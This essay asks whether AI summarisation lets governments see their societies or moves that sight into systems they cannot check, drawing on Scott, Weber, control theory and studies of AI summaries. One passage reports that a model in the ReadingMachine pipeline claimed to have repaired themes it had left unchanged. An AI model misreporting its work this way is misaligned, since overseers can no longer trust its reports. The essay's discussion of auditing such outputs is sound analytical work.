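# Does AI let human rulers see their societies again, or does it move that sight into systems they cannot check?

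## How have rulers seen their societies, and what has stood in the way?

Governments know their countries mostly at second hand. Rulers, meaning any person or body with authority to steer a society, elected or not, depend on censuses, tax returns, inspectors' reports and letters from the public. A minister or party leader usually sees only someone else's interpretation of these sources. Clerks or analysts used to produce it, but increasingly software does, completing in hours what used to take a team of analysts months.

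In 2025, the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the water industry for the British government, received more than 50,000 responses to its call for views. Consult, a program civil servants had built around an AI language model, sorted them into themes in about two hours at a cost of £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. These figures come from a UK government press release, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, which also credits the tool with helping to speed up the decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator. The team went through the responses from stakeholders by hand. If 22 hours was the total working time, the experts had about a second and a half for each of the other responses, so they cannot have checked every one against its assigned theme.

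The officials who drafted recommendations from those themes, and the minister who acted on the recommendations, were therefore relying on a summary of a raw record that probably nobody had read in full. How would they have known if the summary had left out something important? And did the minister learn more about what the public thought than earlier ministers could have, or did that knowledge stay inside a system whose reports the minister had to take on trust?

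### Legibility, and why states simplified

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott gives the best-known account of how states learned to see their societies. He describes the premodern state as "partially blind" because it knew very little about its subjects, including what they owned, what their land yielded and even where they were. He uses "legibility" to mean how far an administration can read a society, whether because somebody has recorded it or rearranged it to make recording easier. Permanent surnames, standard weights and measures, land surveys and population registers made people easier to find, count and tax.

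Rulers' ignorance of their societies made it hard to tax them. In seventeenth-century France, the crown relied on salt and tobacco duties, tolls and the sale of offices because these required little knowledge of anyone's land or income. Communities frequently paid none of the main direct tax on land, and none paid more than a third of what they were assessed. When money ran short, the crown lacked the information to raise it more gently, so it extracted forced loans or billeted soldiers on towns, which often ruined them.

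Scott's fullest example is forestry in Prussia and Saxony from about 1765, when officials who feared a shortage of wood wanted to know how much timber, and so how much revenue, a forest would yield. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann surveyed a sample plot by sending assistants through it side by side with boxes of coloured nails, one colour for each of five sizes of tree. They tagged every tree with a nail, and because each assistant had started with a known number, they could count the trees by subtracting the nails left over. Mathematicians then calculated the saleable wood in a standard tree of each size, compared their results with real trees, and drew up tables from which a forester could estimate the stock and growth of an entire forest. The tables left out the fodder, thatch, resin and medicines that villagers took from the same trees, and this omission let the forester take in the whole forest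 at once.

The foresters then remade the forest to match the tables. They cleared the underbrush and planted single species, often Norway spruce, in straight rows of the same age. The first crop was a great success, but a crop can take eighty years to mature, and the trouble became obvious only with the second planting. Over two or three generations, pure spruce commonly lost 20 to 30 percent of its production. The foresters had ignored or cleared away the fallen wood, insects and fungi that maintained the soil, and wood production, the one number they cared about, depended on that soil. Even with every entry in the tables correct, this damage could happen because the tables left these things out.

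States settle for such a thin picture partly because reading takes time and attention. Herbert Simon, an American scholar of organisations who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978, coined the term "bounded rationality" for decision-making with limited knowledge, time and ability to calculate. People in this position look until they find an option that is good enough, rather than comparing every option to pick the best. Organisations help by dividing large problems into parts and giving each person only what they can handle. Simon also pointed out that more information does not remove the difficulty, because taking it in uses up attention, which is scarce.

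Modern governments face this problem as much as Prussian foresters did. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Consult (GOV.UK)*, a directory entry on the British tool, estimates that a consultation with 30,000 responses occupies about 25 analysts for three months, or roughly twenty responses per analyst per working day, including time to write the report. An archived government page, *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, puts the cost of the manual method at up to £100,000 per consultation. At that cost, a ministry reads the responses of a few organisations closely and samples or skims the rest.

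Scott attributes simplification partly to expense, but he says it is "also a question of purpose". Officials wanted taxes, conscripts and public order, and they had no reason to find out more than those jobs required. He compares their records to abridged maps, which show only the parts of reality that interest the official. If he is right, cheap reading removes only one of the two causes of simplification, because a finance ministry that could read everything might still ask only about revenue.

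Legibility concerns what an administration can record. Whether the ruler can tell what is going on is a slightly different matter, which engineers would call observability. In control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and other changing systems, a system is observable if someone can work out its internal state by watching only its outputs over time. A boiler's operator cannot look inside, but the pressure and temperature gauges may be enough to show its condition. If a safe condition and a dangerous one produce the same readings, watching the gauges more closely will not help. For a ruler, the outputs are whatever reaches the desk, and the state is the condition of the society. The German forests were extremely legible, but during the first crop, a stand of spruce that was using up its soil grew like a healthy one.

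### What happens to a report on its way up

Few rulers see measurements of their societies directly. The information usually passes through several layers of officials, and each layer shortens it. A district officer's forty pages become a paragraph in the provincial report and perhaps a line in the ministry's. If each of six layers passes on half of what it receives, the ruler gets one sixty-fourth. Even honest, sensible officials have to guess what the next reader will care about, so they are likely to leave out anything that nobody has thought to ask about yet.

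Subordinates also distort reports on purpose. A local official knows which news will please the ruler and who will be blamed for bad news, and so may overstate a harvest or omit a protest. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, the difficulty of directing someone who knows more than you do and wants something different. Both conditions are necessary, since an official who shared the ruler's goals could simply report what they knew, and one whom the ruler could watch constantly would have little room to mislead. Here the ruler is the principal and the official is the agent, like a patient and a doctor, or shareholders and a manager.

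A ruler reading a report cannot distinguish honest loss of detail from deliberate slanting. If a paragraph has been cut, the ruler cannot tell whether someone thought it dull or dangerous, or even that it is missing. The two problems need different remedies. More staff or a faster way of reading lets more detail through, but does nothing about a subordinate's motives. To guard against those, a ruler needs a source of information that the subordinate does not control.

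### Weber's amateur and the trained official

The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) thought that this dependence came with modern government of any kind. In the chapter "Bureaucracy" of his posthumous *Economy and Society*, he describes the political master as a "dilettante facing the expert", whether that master is a king, a president, a parliament or a whole people with the power to hold referendums. His example is Frederick the Great of Prussia, an absolute monarch who issued angry decrees for the abolition of serfdom. Frederick's officials took them for the passing ideas of an amateur and ignored them.

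Weber believed that an absolute monarch was in some ways worse placed than a constitutional one, because the absolute monarch can learn only from officials, while the constitutional king can also hear public criticism of them. A ruler who silences the critics loses a check on the officials' reports. Weber added that officials strengthen their position by keeping their knowledge secret, well beyond what diplomacy or defence requires, and that they prefer a poorly informed parliament. He also noticed that they have less reason than a business to get their facts right, because a firm that miscalculates loses money and may fail, whereas an error in official statistics has no direct consequences for the official responsible.

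Weber took up the remedies in a 1918 essay on parliament and government in Germany, included in *Political Writings*. He divides what officials know into two parts. One is technical knowledge, which comes from specialist training. The other, which he calls official information, is the concrete facts of a case, which only officials can get, through the machinery of their office. Outsiders can make up for a lack of technical knowledge by hiring rival experts, but no amount of expertise can replace official information, because the facts are in the files.

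So Weber proposed that a parliamentary committee should be able to summon officials, cross-examine experts under oath and, where necessary, send for files, inspect things on the spot and question witnesses. The Reichstag, the German parliament of the day, could do none of this. He wanted the power mainly as a threat that would make heads of departments give a proper account of themselves without an inquiry. He did not expect committees to use it constantly or to publish long reports. *Federal Constitutional Court Defines the Power of Parliamentary Minorities* (2002), an article in the *German Law Journal*, recounts that he also wanted a minority of members to be able to start an inquiry. The Weimar constitution of 1919 gave that right to one fifth of them. This seems sensible, since the majority has usually put the government in office and has little wish to embarrass it.

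An older remedy was to set experts against each other. Early modern princes used councils in which the responsible specialist submitted a paper, other members gave their reasoned opinions, and the prince approved or rejected the result. Weber saw that this gave the prince the benefit of expert knowledge while preventing any single expert from steering him. The process was slow, and rulers gave it up when they came to value speed and a single line of command over thorough preparation.

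None of these devices turns the amateur into an expert. Weber accepted that a permanent official will nearly always know a department's business better than the minister does, in England as much as in Germany. He thought this proper, since choosing political goals is not a matter of expertise. He asked only that someone outside the office be able to establish the facts "independently of the good will of the official". Many rulers failed that test long before computers existed, because they acted on reports they could not check.

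### What a language model does with a pile of documents

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every word, or part of a word, that might come next. Its developers adjust its billions of internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting an enormous body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions. To classify a consultation response, a program gives the model an instruction, a list of permitted labels and the response, and the model generates a label that its training makes probable. It writes summaries in the same way, piece by piece, with each piece depending on the text it received and what it has produced so far. This method can handle bad spelling and people making the same point in different words, which older programs that counted keywords could not. But because the model writes new sentences, they are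 not linked to the passages they are based on unless the designers add a way to do this. The internal numbers are also unlabelled, so an official cannot use them to look up why the model chose one theme over another.

Consult chains several such steps. DSIT, the British science and technology department, described them in a public record in May 2025. The model first marks each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. It then lists the topics in each batch of responses, merges these lists into a much shorter master list, and rewords that list in neutral terms. Finally, it goes back over every response and assigns topics from the master list, giving a reason each time. The master list sets the categories for the count, as Beckmann's coloured nails did. If a concern is lost in the merging, it has no label and the last pass cannot count it. DSIT acknowledges in the record that the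 model's decision-making is opaque. As a safeguard, the department treats the output as a first analysis, which civil servants review, edit and combine with what they know of the subject.

People also choose how the model will read texts. Turobov and Coyle (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, analysed 63 United Nations texts with four methods and found no technical criterion for preferring one to another. Somebody has to weigh speed and cost against depth and oversight, and that choice shapes the evidence a government acts on, much as the interest in timber shaped the foresters' tables.

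People disagree about how such systems affect what rulers can see. One view is that AI brings restored observability, in which governments can listen on a scale no staff could manage, so human rulers can learn more about their societies than before and check what they learn. Beth Simone Noveck takes this view, with conditions, in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (2026). The other view is that AI brings displaced observability, in which society becomes "legible to someone or something else", as the Belfer Center's *Seeing Like a Data Structure* puts it, while the people in charge receive reports they cannot check.

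## How can we tell whether rulers see more or only receive better reports?

A minister who gets faster, clearer briefings may understand the country better than before, or the briefings may just be better written. Observability counts as restored only if the ruler can work out more of what a decision depends on than earlier rulers could. The ruler, or an auditor who does not rely on the summary, must also be able to find out when the summary is wrong. Without that check, observability has at best been displaced to the model or its operator, however much they can work out.

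On this definition, a minister who receives perfectly accurate reports but cannot check them does not see society, because the minister would have no way of noticing if the reports became less accurate next year. People also rely on thermometers without checking them, but somebody calibrates thermometers against a known temperature, and anyone who doubts one can buy another.

### What a ruler can work out from a total

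Rudolf Kalman worked out the exact condition for observability around 1960. *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman 1963) states it for linear systems, in which the change in each quantity is a weighted sum of the present values, with fixed weights. The hidden state is a list of n numbers, x. In each period a matrix A turns x into Ax, and the observer sees only y = Cx, where C describes what the instruments pick up. One period later the observer sees CAx, then CA²x, and so on. Each reading gives one or more equations about the same starting x, and the observer needs n independent equations to solve for it. The system is therefore observable exactly when the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, CA² and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ has full rank, meaning that n of its rows are independent.

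Suppose hardship is 10 in a northern district and 30 in a southern one, and the ruler sees only the total, 40, which many other pairs of numbers would also give. If hardship falls each period to 0.9 of its previous level in the north and 0.5 in the south, the next total is 9 + 15 = 24. A ruler who knows both rates now has two equations: north + south = 40, and 0.9 × north + 0.5 × south = 24. Subtracting half of the first from the second leaves 0.4 × north = 4, so the north was initially at 10 and the south at 30. In Kalman's terms, C is (1, 1) and CA is (0.9, 0.5). Neither row is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2 and the system is observable.

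If hardship shrinks to 0.9 of its level in both districts, CA is (0.9, 0.9), which is 0.9 times C. The totals run 40, 36, 32.4 whether the districts start at 20 and 20 or at 0 and 40, so no series of totals, however long, can show how hardship is divided between them. Kalman shows more generally that when several quantities each change at their own fixed rate and the observer sees only one combined figure, the observer can recover the quantities only if all the rates differ. As with the boiler's gauges, closer reading would not help, even by an AI model. The ruler would need another measurement, such as a count taken in one of the districts.

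Whether a ruler can see society depends on what the ruler has to decide. A treasury fixing the size of a national relief fund needs only the total, which it can forecast even when the rates are equal, but the ministry sending the lorries has to know where to send them. *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks* (Montanari, Duan and colleagues, 2022) gives the condition for recovering only the quantity one needs. If that quantity is Fx, an observer can recover it if and only if adding the rows of F to Kalman's matrix does not raise the rank. The row for the total, (1, 1), is already in the matrix and leaves the rank unchanged, while the row for the north alone, (1, 0), raises it. The paper applies the method to epidemics, using data from places where testing was plentiful to infer the share of people infected where it was scarce.

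Even when the rates differ, the ruler has to know which rate belongs to which district. With exact figures, a ruler who knew neither rate could calculate both from four successive totals (40, 24, 15.6 and 11.04), but not which rate belonged to which district. A ruler who assigned them the wrong way round would conclude that the north was at 30 and the south at 10, and would send most of the relief to the wrong district, while every later total would still fit.

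Real societies have far more than two rates, and the rates keep changing. In *Structural Identifiability and Observability of Compartmental Models of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Massonis, Banga and Villaverde (2020) tested whether the available measurements would reveal the hidden state and the unknown rates in 36 models of the epidemic. They had to analyse 255 versions to cover the plausible choices of what to measure and which rates might vary over time. An AI model may have learned regularities in such rates from its training that the ministry using it has never worked out. The model could then infer the hidden state from totals that would not be enough for the ministry to do so.

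### When a summary is enough

AI adds a step between society and the ruler. The model receives the outputs y, which might be totals or 50,000 consultation responses, and computes from y a summary s for the ruler. This step is limited by the data-processing inequality, I(x; s) ≤ I(x; y), where the mutual information I(x; y) measures how much knowing y reduces uncertainty about x. The summary therefore cannot be more informative about society than y was. If the totals cannot separate the two districts, a summary that names the poorer one is either a guess or based on something besides the totals. With a language model it is often the latter, because the training data also count as input. A summary can therefore contain facts about society that appear nowhere in the consultation, and the ruler may not be able to tell which facts those are.

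A summary can tell a ruler with limited time more than the full set of responses would, although the inequality rules this out for a ruler with unlimited time. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) points out that the inequality ignores the work of reading. An encrypted message formally contains everything in the plain version, but it is useless to someone who cannot decrypt it. Similarly, 50,000 responses are not much more useful to a minister with an hour to read them. The paper instead measures usable information, which is how much a message improves the predictions of a reader limited to certain methods. By this measure, processing can create information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a newer measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data.

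A summary can also lose detail without harming the decision. The American statistician David Blackwell showed that one source of information serves every possible decision-maker at least as well as another exactly when the second is a "garbling" of the first, meaning that someone could produce it from the first by merging or randomising its values. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) removed the last restrictions on this result, and QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains it in these terms. A summary that draws only on the record is a garbling of that record, so someone with time to read everything would never do better with the summary, though they might do equally well on a particular decision.

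An example using the lecture's numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose half of all districts are in trouble, and each district's report reads "hardship", "unclear" or "no hardship". The probabilities of these reports are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for a district in trouble, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for one that is fine. A summary replaces each "unclear" with "hardship" or "no hardship" by tossing a coin, so it is right three times in four. If the ruler only has to decide whether to send aid, and both mistakes are equally bad, the full reports also lead to the right choice three times in four, because the ruler can do no better than a coin toss on the unclear ones. The summary is therefore sufficient for that decision.

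The ruler could also send inspectors, who always find the truth, to 30 percent of districts. With the full reports, the ruler would send them to the unclear cases and be right 90 percent of the time. The summary doesn't show which cases were unclear, so the ruler would have to send them more or less at random and would be right only 82.5 percent of the time.

*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) measured losses of this kind in financial documents. Two AI models read 300 sections of quarterly filings in which managers of large American companies discuss their results, and judged whether the outlook for investors was good, neutral or bad. The models then judged again from an AI-written summary about 4 percent as long. With a simple instruction to summarise, the verdict changed in 31.5 percent of cases, compared with 7.0 percent when the models reread the original. The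 summaries were plausible and fluent, but caveats, comparisons and offsetting facts made up 9 percent of their content, down from 25 percent in the originals. Adding these back restored the original verdict in 37 percent of the changed cases, about twice the rate for other omitted facts. An instruction to keep such context reduced the share of changed verdicts to 21.2 percent.

The readers in this experiment were AI models, and officials might react differently to a missing caveat. A ministry could run the same test on its own staff by giving some the record and others the summary, then comparing their decisions.

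### Finding out when the summary is wrong

In Xu and colleagues' encryption example, the encryption key is public, so anyone who receives the decrypted message can encrypt it again and compare the result with the original encrypted message. But nobody can reconstruct the responses from a summary, because many different sets of responses could have produced it, so the ruler needs some other way to catch a false report.

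A spare reading can reveal a false total. In the example with different rates, two totals are just enough to solve for the two districts, so a false total produces a false answer. If someone reports the second total as 26 instead of 24, the ruler gets 15 for the north and 25 for the south, which looks reasonable. But those figures imply a third total of 18.4, so when the third total is 15.6, the ruler knows that something is wrong. The ruler still doesn't know which total is false, since each pair of totals gives a different answer.

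Lee, Shim and Eun (2018) prove in *On Redundant Observability* that, in a control system under attack, an observer can always detect false data from up to q sensors exactly when the state would remain observable after any q sensors were removed. A sensor that supplies many readings still counts as one. If a single office supplies all three totals, the condition fails, because removing that office would leave the ruler with no data. An official there who knows the rates can report 40, 28 and 21.2, which are consistent with hardship of 20 in each district. A model that writes the list of themes, the statistics and the executive summary is also a single source.

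*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) argues that when rulers cannot check what they are given, they keep the formal right to decide, but practical power passes to whoever filters the records and drafts the decisions. It calls this the "verification gap". One of its examples is the Tang court in China after the An Lushan rebellion of the eighth century. The emperors wanted military orders to travel faster than the civil service could carry them, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. The eunuchs came to decide which reports reached the emperor first and which had to wait, so they did not always need to falsify anything to influence him.

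### Four outcomes and how to test for them

There are four possible outcomes, depending on who can work out the state of society and who can check the answer. A model "sees" society here only in the sense that its reports would match the world if somebody compared the two.

| Outcome | Who can work out the state of society? | Can an official reach the raw record? | Does an official notice a planted error? | What does a different model show? |
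|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rulers see and can check (restored observability) | The ruler, with the model's help | Yes, from any statement in the summary | Usually, omissions included | Officials settle any differences from the record |
| Only the model sees (displaced observability) | No person, though the reports are accurate | No, or the official cannot make sense of it | No | Perhaps the same picture, but nobody can settle a difference |
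| The model's owner sees (displaced observability) | The company or agency that runs the model | Only if the owner allows it | No, though the owner's staff may | Officials cannot find out without the owner's help |
| Nobody sees, but the reports look good | Nobody | Perhaps, but nobody looks, or the facts are not in it | No | A different picture, or the same mistake |

A government may be in different positions on different questions, so the tests apply to one kind of decision at a time. All four outcomes can look alike to a minister who only reads the briefings. To tell an accurate model from one that merely writes well, somebody has to compare its reports with the world, perhaps by visiting a district or waiting for a survey. Doing this regularly provides a check on the model and begins to restore the ruler's sight.

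Public records of AI failures may not settle the question either. Niu compared countries from 2016 to 2024 and found fewer publicly recorded failures in those with more capable and more digitised states. Niu suspects that such states absorb failures before the public hears of them, but they may instead have fewer failures, and a count of recorded incidents cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

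The simplest test of access is to pick a sentence in a briefing and ask an official for the passages behind it. This exposes invented claims. To find omissions, the official has to choose some responses from the raw record and check whether the briefing includes their content. If a supplier holds the only copy of the record, the ministry cannot run either check without the supplier's permission.

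Planting known errors in summaries shows how often reviewers would catch real ones. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which reviewing physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of planted errors, and about the same share of omissions. In another study it cites, clinicians with the source document beside them found about half of the omissions. AI reviewers can do better on some material. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best system caught 71. All the systems together caught 93, and the seven they missed were all deletions. A test that plants only false statements would therefore overstate how well reviewers perform.

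It is easy to run a different model on the same record, and if the models disagree, at least one has got something wrong or left something out. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) argues that leading models disagree so widely that the choice of model determines the pattern of errors, which can change a study's findings. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the models are right. When models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate models were, the more their errors coincided.

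*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a formula for the probability that two models both accept a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, that probability is p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)). With error rates of 10 and 5 percent, two models whose errors were independent would both accept 0.5 percent of false claims. With a correlation of 0.25, roughly what the paper reports for models' written answers, they would both accept about 2.1 percent, four times as many. In the paper's tests on true-or-false claims, up to 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation but made little difference to the number of shared mistakes.

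They also describe a partial check that doesn't require knowing the right answers. An auditor asks each model about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. If both models accept that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and also that it is larger, they share an error. If both accept only the false claim, their answers are consistent and the check finds nothing. The ruler who swapped the two districts' rates is also consistent but wrong, and would have to send someone to one of the districts to discover the mistake.

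## Why might AI let rulers see society in fine grain?

Tax forms have boxes because somebody has to add up the answers. A state that asked every household to explain its circumstances in a letter would once have needed a huge number of clerks to read the replies, so it asked for a few figures instead. The case for restored observability begins with the claim that AI can now do this reading. If states simplified because reading took too much labor, and it now takes little, officials can let people describe their lives in their own words and look for patterns afterwards.

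The price of machine reading has fallen steeply. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the price of matching GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. For other tests and levels of performance, the factor ranged from 9 to 900, although the steepest falls were recent and may not last. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that the price of a token, the fragment of text by which suppliers charge, fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Prices have fallen more slowly for some harder work, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate of about threefold a year for problems from a difficult mathematics competition. Sorting consultation responses is much easier than that, and Consult processed 50,000 of them for £240, or about half a penny each, not counting the experts' time.

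### Reading first and sorting afterwards

Morrissey (2026), in *ReadingMachine*, describes a program that takes advantage of these prices. It cuts each document into passages of about 3,500 characters, and a language model lists the claims in each passage that bear on the user's questions. The program groups similar claims, and the model drafts themes from the groups, with a separate heading for claims that contradict each other, because models tend to smooth over disagreement. After the model summarises a theme, the program checks which claims are missing from the summary and has the model put them back. It then redraws the themes if the restored claims fit them badly. Consult, by contrast, fixes its master list before making its final count. ReadingMachine extracted more than 17,500 claims from 152 documents on industrial policy and linked each claim to its source.

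This was a single large run with no formal comparison against other methods. When the model had many missing claims to put back, the final text lost about a third of the citations, though Morrissey thinks most of the claims survived. When told to repair overloaded themes, the model sometimes left them unchanged but reported that it had repaired them. Morrissey got better results by giving the model narrower tasks and using ordinary code to insert its corrections.

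Even a perfect list of 17,500 claims would take one person about 73 hours to read, at 15 seconds each. Using a model to read documents therefore shifts the shortage of human attention from the documents to the model's account of them. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), an essay in the *Harvard Journal on Legislation*, argues that American agencies should use language models only as fast as their staff can review the output, and not at all where checking takes as much effort as doing the work by hand. It leaves open whether summarising thousands of public comments passes that test.

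Officials may also have reasons to keep fixed categories. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines published documents on how institutions involve communities in governing AI. It finds that procurement terms, ethics templates and reporting formats set the categories before any community member has spoken. These categories leave out refusal and objections to the whole project, which would constrain the institution most. Such documents cannot show what officials heard in meetings, but a form with no space for "do not build this" would omit that objection however easy it became to read responses. ReadingMachine has a similar limit because its user writes the questions that determine which claims the model extracts.

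### Descriptions that keep the context

If officials did drop the boxes, they could read much more than opinions about a proposal. In *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) borrow a distinction from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz. A thin description gives the bare facts or figures, while a thick one adds the context that explains what they mean to the people involved. Their example is the Kula Ring, in which Trobriand Islanders crossed dangerous water in small boats to exchange necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. A ledger would show a costly trade in useless goods, and an observer could make sense of it only by knowing that the objects brought social standing.

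Until recently only people could write and interpret thick descriptions, so institutions that dealt with millions of people relied on thin ones. A health service aims at something as broad as well-being but manages itself by length of stay and readmission rates. Kommers and colleagues think language models can do some of the interpreting, and their most concrete proposal builds on qualitative coding, a method from social science. A researcher studying distress on social media might write a paragraph about how enraged people use punctuation, then have assistants score each post against it from 0 to 3. Each study needs its own coding scheme, which takes expertise to write. A model could draft a scheme to suit the material and apply it, while professional coders scored some of the same posts as a check. The result would still be a number, but the categories would come from the material instead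 of being set in advance.

Suppose a health ministry knows only that few people in a valley use its clinic. The ministry might learn from a thick description that they distrust the family who run the clinic. Because the description would be in ordinary language, people in the valley could read it and point out mistakes, which they could hardly do with a coefficient in a statistical model.

Kommers and colleagues make limited claims in a position paper that reports no experiment. They do not argue that models understand meaning or that a text has one correct interpretation, and they want human coders to stay involved. They treat it as an open question whether models can interpret people's behaviour about as well as skilled humans. They also concede that a system might appear to do away with standard categories while applying one culture's assumptions to everybody, making the standardisation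 "harder to discern". That would be worse than a form, since anyone can see which boxes a form lacks. But if the method worked well, a state could use it to search private writing for disloyalty.

### When local knowledge can travel

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. One of his examples was knowing which ships or lorries are about to travel half empty. Such knowledge is often hard to put into words, and it may be out of date by the time it reaches the planner. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, use a mathematical model to work out how Hayek's argument changes if AI can collect this knowledge.

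The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. Each of the three decides how much effort to invest in things like learning the neighbourhood's tastes, and no contract can fix that effort in advance. They therefore invest according to the share of the proceeds they expect, which depends on who owns the cafés. The model divides the proceeds by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average amount it adds by joining, taken over every order in which the three could join one at a time. The managers can work together only through headquarters.

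Three parties can arrive in six orders. In two of them a manager comes last and adds the same amount whoever owns the cafés. In one, the manager joins headquarters before the other manager arrives. In the other three, the manager arrives before headquarters and has to work alone.

The comparison now depends on two numbers, the coordination multiplier, λ, and the local autonomy parameter, α. If an extra bit of effort yields 1 when headquarters directs one café, it yields λ when headquarters directs both cafés together and α when the manager runs the café alone. If the managers own their cafés, the four orders in which ownership matters give each manager an incentive of 1/6 + α/2. If headquarters owns both, those orders give λ/6, because a manager without a café produces nothing alone. The incentive is stronger under central ownership when λ > 1 + 3α. If α is 0.2, for example, λ has to exceed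 1.6.

Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership is certain to produce more above this threshold. It may also produce more below the threshold if headquarters' own effort matters enough.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's objection by assuming that each café is useless without its manager's local knowledge, which nobody can transfer. When headquarters is working with only one manager, the other café is worthless, so the gain from directing both disappears. The manager's incentive is 1/6 under central ownership and 1/6 + α/2 under local ownership, while headquarters' incentives are the same under both. Local ownership is therefore better as long as a manager can achieve anything alone, however large λ would have been. If AI turns the manager's knowledge into records that headquarters can own, the original threshold of 1 + 3α applies again.

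A headquarters that owns the records must also be able to process them. If it can process only K of N similar branches, central ownership is certain to be better in the model when λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N+1)/(N−1)). For 100 branches and an α of 0.2, that threshold is about 12 if headquarters can process ten branches and about 1.2 if it can process all 100.

If the same argument applies to a ministry and its districts as to a headquarters and its cafés, AI makes central government more workable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes from business, and much of it is older than language models. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a system at headquarters to instruct shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. Both companies moved decisions to headquarters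 once it had the data. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite the growing market share of large retailers, but this is weaker evidence because takeovers and economies of scale would produce it too.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's mathematical model does not account for whether anyone at headquarters understands what they own. Their list of newly transferable knowledge includes old records that software can digitise and the unwritten know-how of experienced staff, which an AI model can pick up from transcripts. It also includes "patterns no human could feasibly enumerate", such as those that AI models use to detect fraud. These patterns support the opposite case. Headquarters can own and profit from a file of model weights, the internal numbers that hold what an AI model has learned, although nobody there can list what it contains. In the mathematical model, headquarters then has the knowledge. For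 a ruler who could not check the resulting fraud warnings, this would be displaced observability.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Hayek's defenders object that collecting what people know is only part of the problem. The economist Daron Acemoglu, writing for Project Syndicate in 2023, points out that Hayek cared about how a society creates information as well as how it uses it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and its users have a reason to economise even if they don't know the cause. Those who find substitutes learn something that was in no database when the price rose. In *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, Heng-Fu Zou replies to Acemoglu, and to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, arguing that much economic knowledge comes into being only when people act independently and bear the profit or loss. A simulated price therefore cannot replace one that buyers and sellers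 have agreed on.

This is a good argument against replacing markets with a planner, because a model cannot use the results of experiments nobody has run. It is a much weaker argument against the claim that rulers could see more of what already exists. A government doesn't need to know the future price of tin to find out which districts are short of food or why patients avoid a clinic. Zou accepts that AI may improve planning inside firms and governments.

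The objection still matters if a ruler uses AI's detailed view of society to take decisions away from local people. Headquarters can learn from its sales records that customers like peppermint ice cream only if some shop has tried stocking it. If shops may stock only what headquarters chooses, they will try fewer things and the records will contain fewer surprises. The ruler would likewise have less to learn from records, however clearly AI showed them.

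The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made a related argument about prediction. According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025), his main example is a challenge in which 160 research teams used years of data on families with unmarried parents to predict how those families would fare the following year. Their models did "only slightly better" than chance. This is a reason to doubt that AI will let rulers foresee individual lives, but observability concerns only the present, and it is much easier to notice that a family is behind on rent now than to predict its eviction next year.

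Acemoglu also doubts that better information would have prevented some of the worst failures of central planning. Stalin had enough information about Ukraine in the early 1930s, and he used it to extract as much grain as possible while five million people died. So a ruler who can see society in fine grain may do more harm. That is a reason to worry about rulers regaining this ability, but it doesn't show that they can't regain it.

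### More attention for officials

In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, headquarters can process only a limited number of branches, which is a version of Herbert Simon's bounded rationality. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply the same idea to the state in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of decision, and they expect it to ease the limits on what officials can take in and compare. Several AI agents might share a policy analyst's work, with one reading licensing rules while others check case law or ask outsiders for data. A human administrator would then approve or reject their combined recommendation.

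Bullock and colleagues use American tax audits to illustrate what a state might gain. The Internal Revenue Service uses software with fixed rules to open audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. The agency targets these returns because they are simple enough for the rules to handle. This helps explain why claimants face a high audit rate, which falls especially hard on Black single mothers. Software that could take account of circumstances might not open a case over a minor discrepancy, and it could handle the complicated returns of the rich. This is a forecast, which Bullock and colleagues have not tested.

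More information may not be enough to change what a department does. Bullock and colleagues cite a field evaluation in which a model identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The tax department still followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for acting on the warnings.

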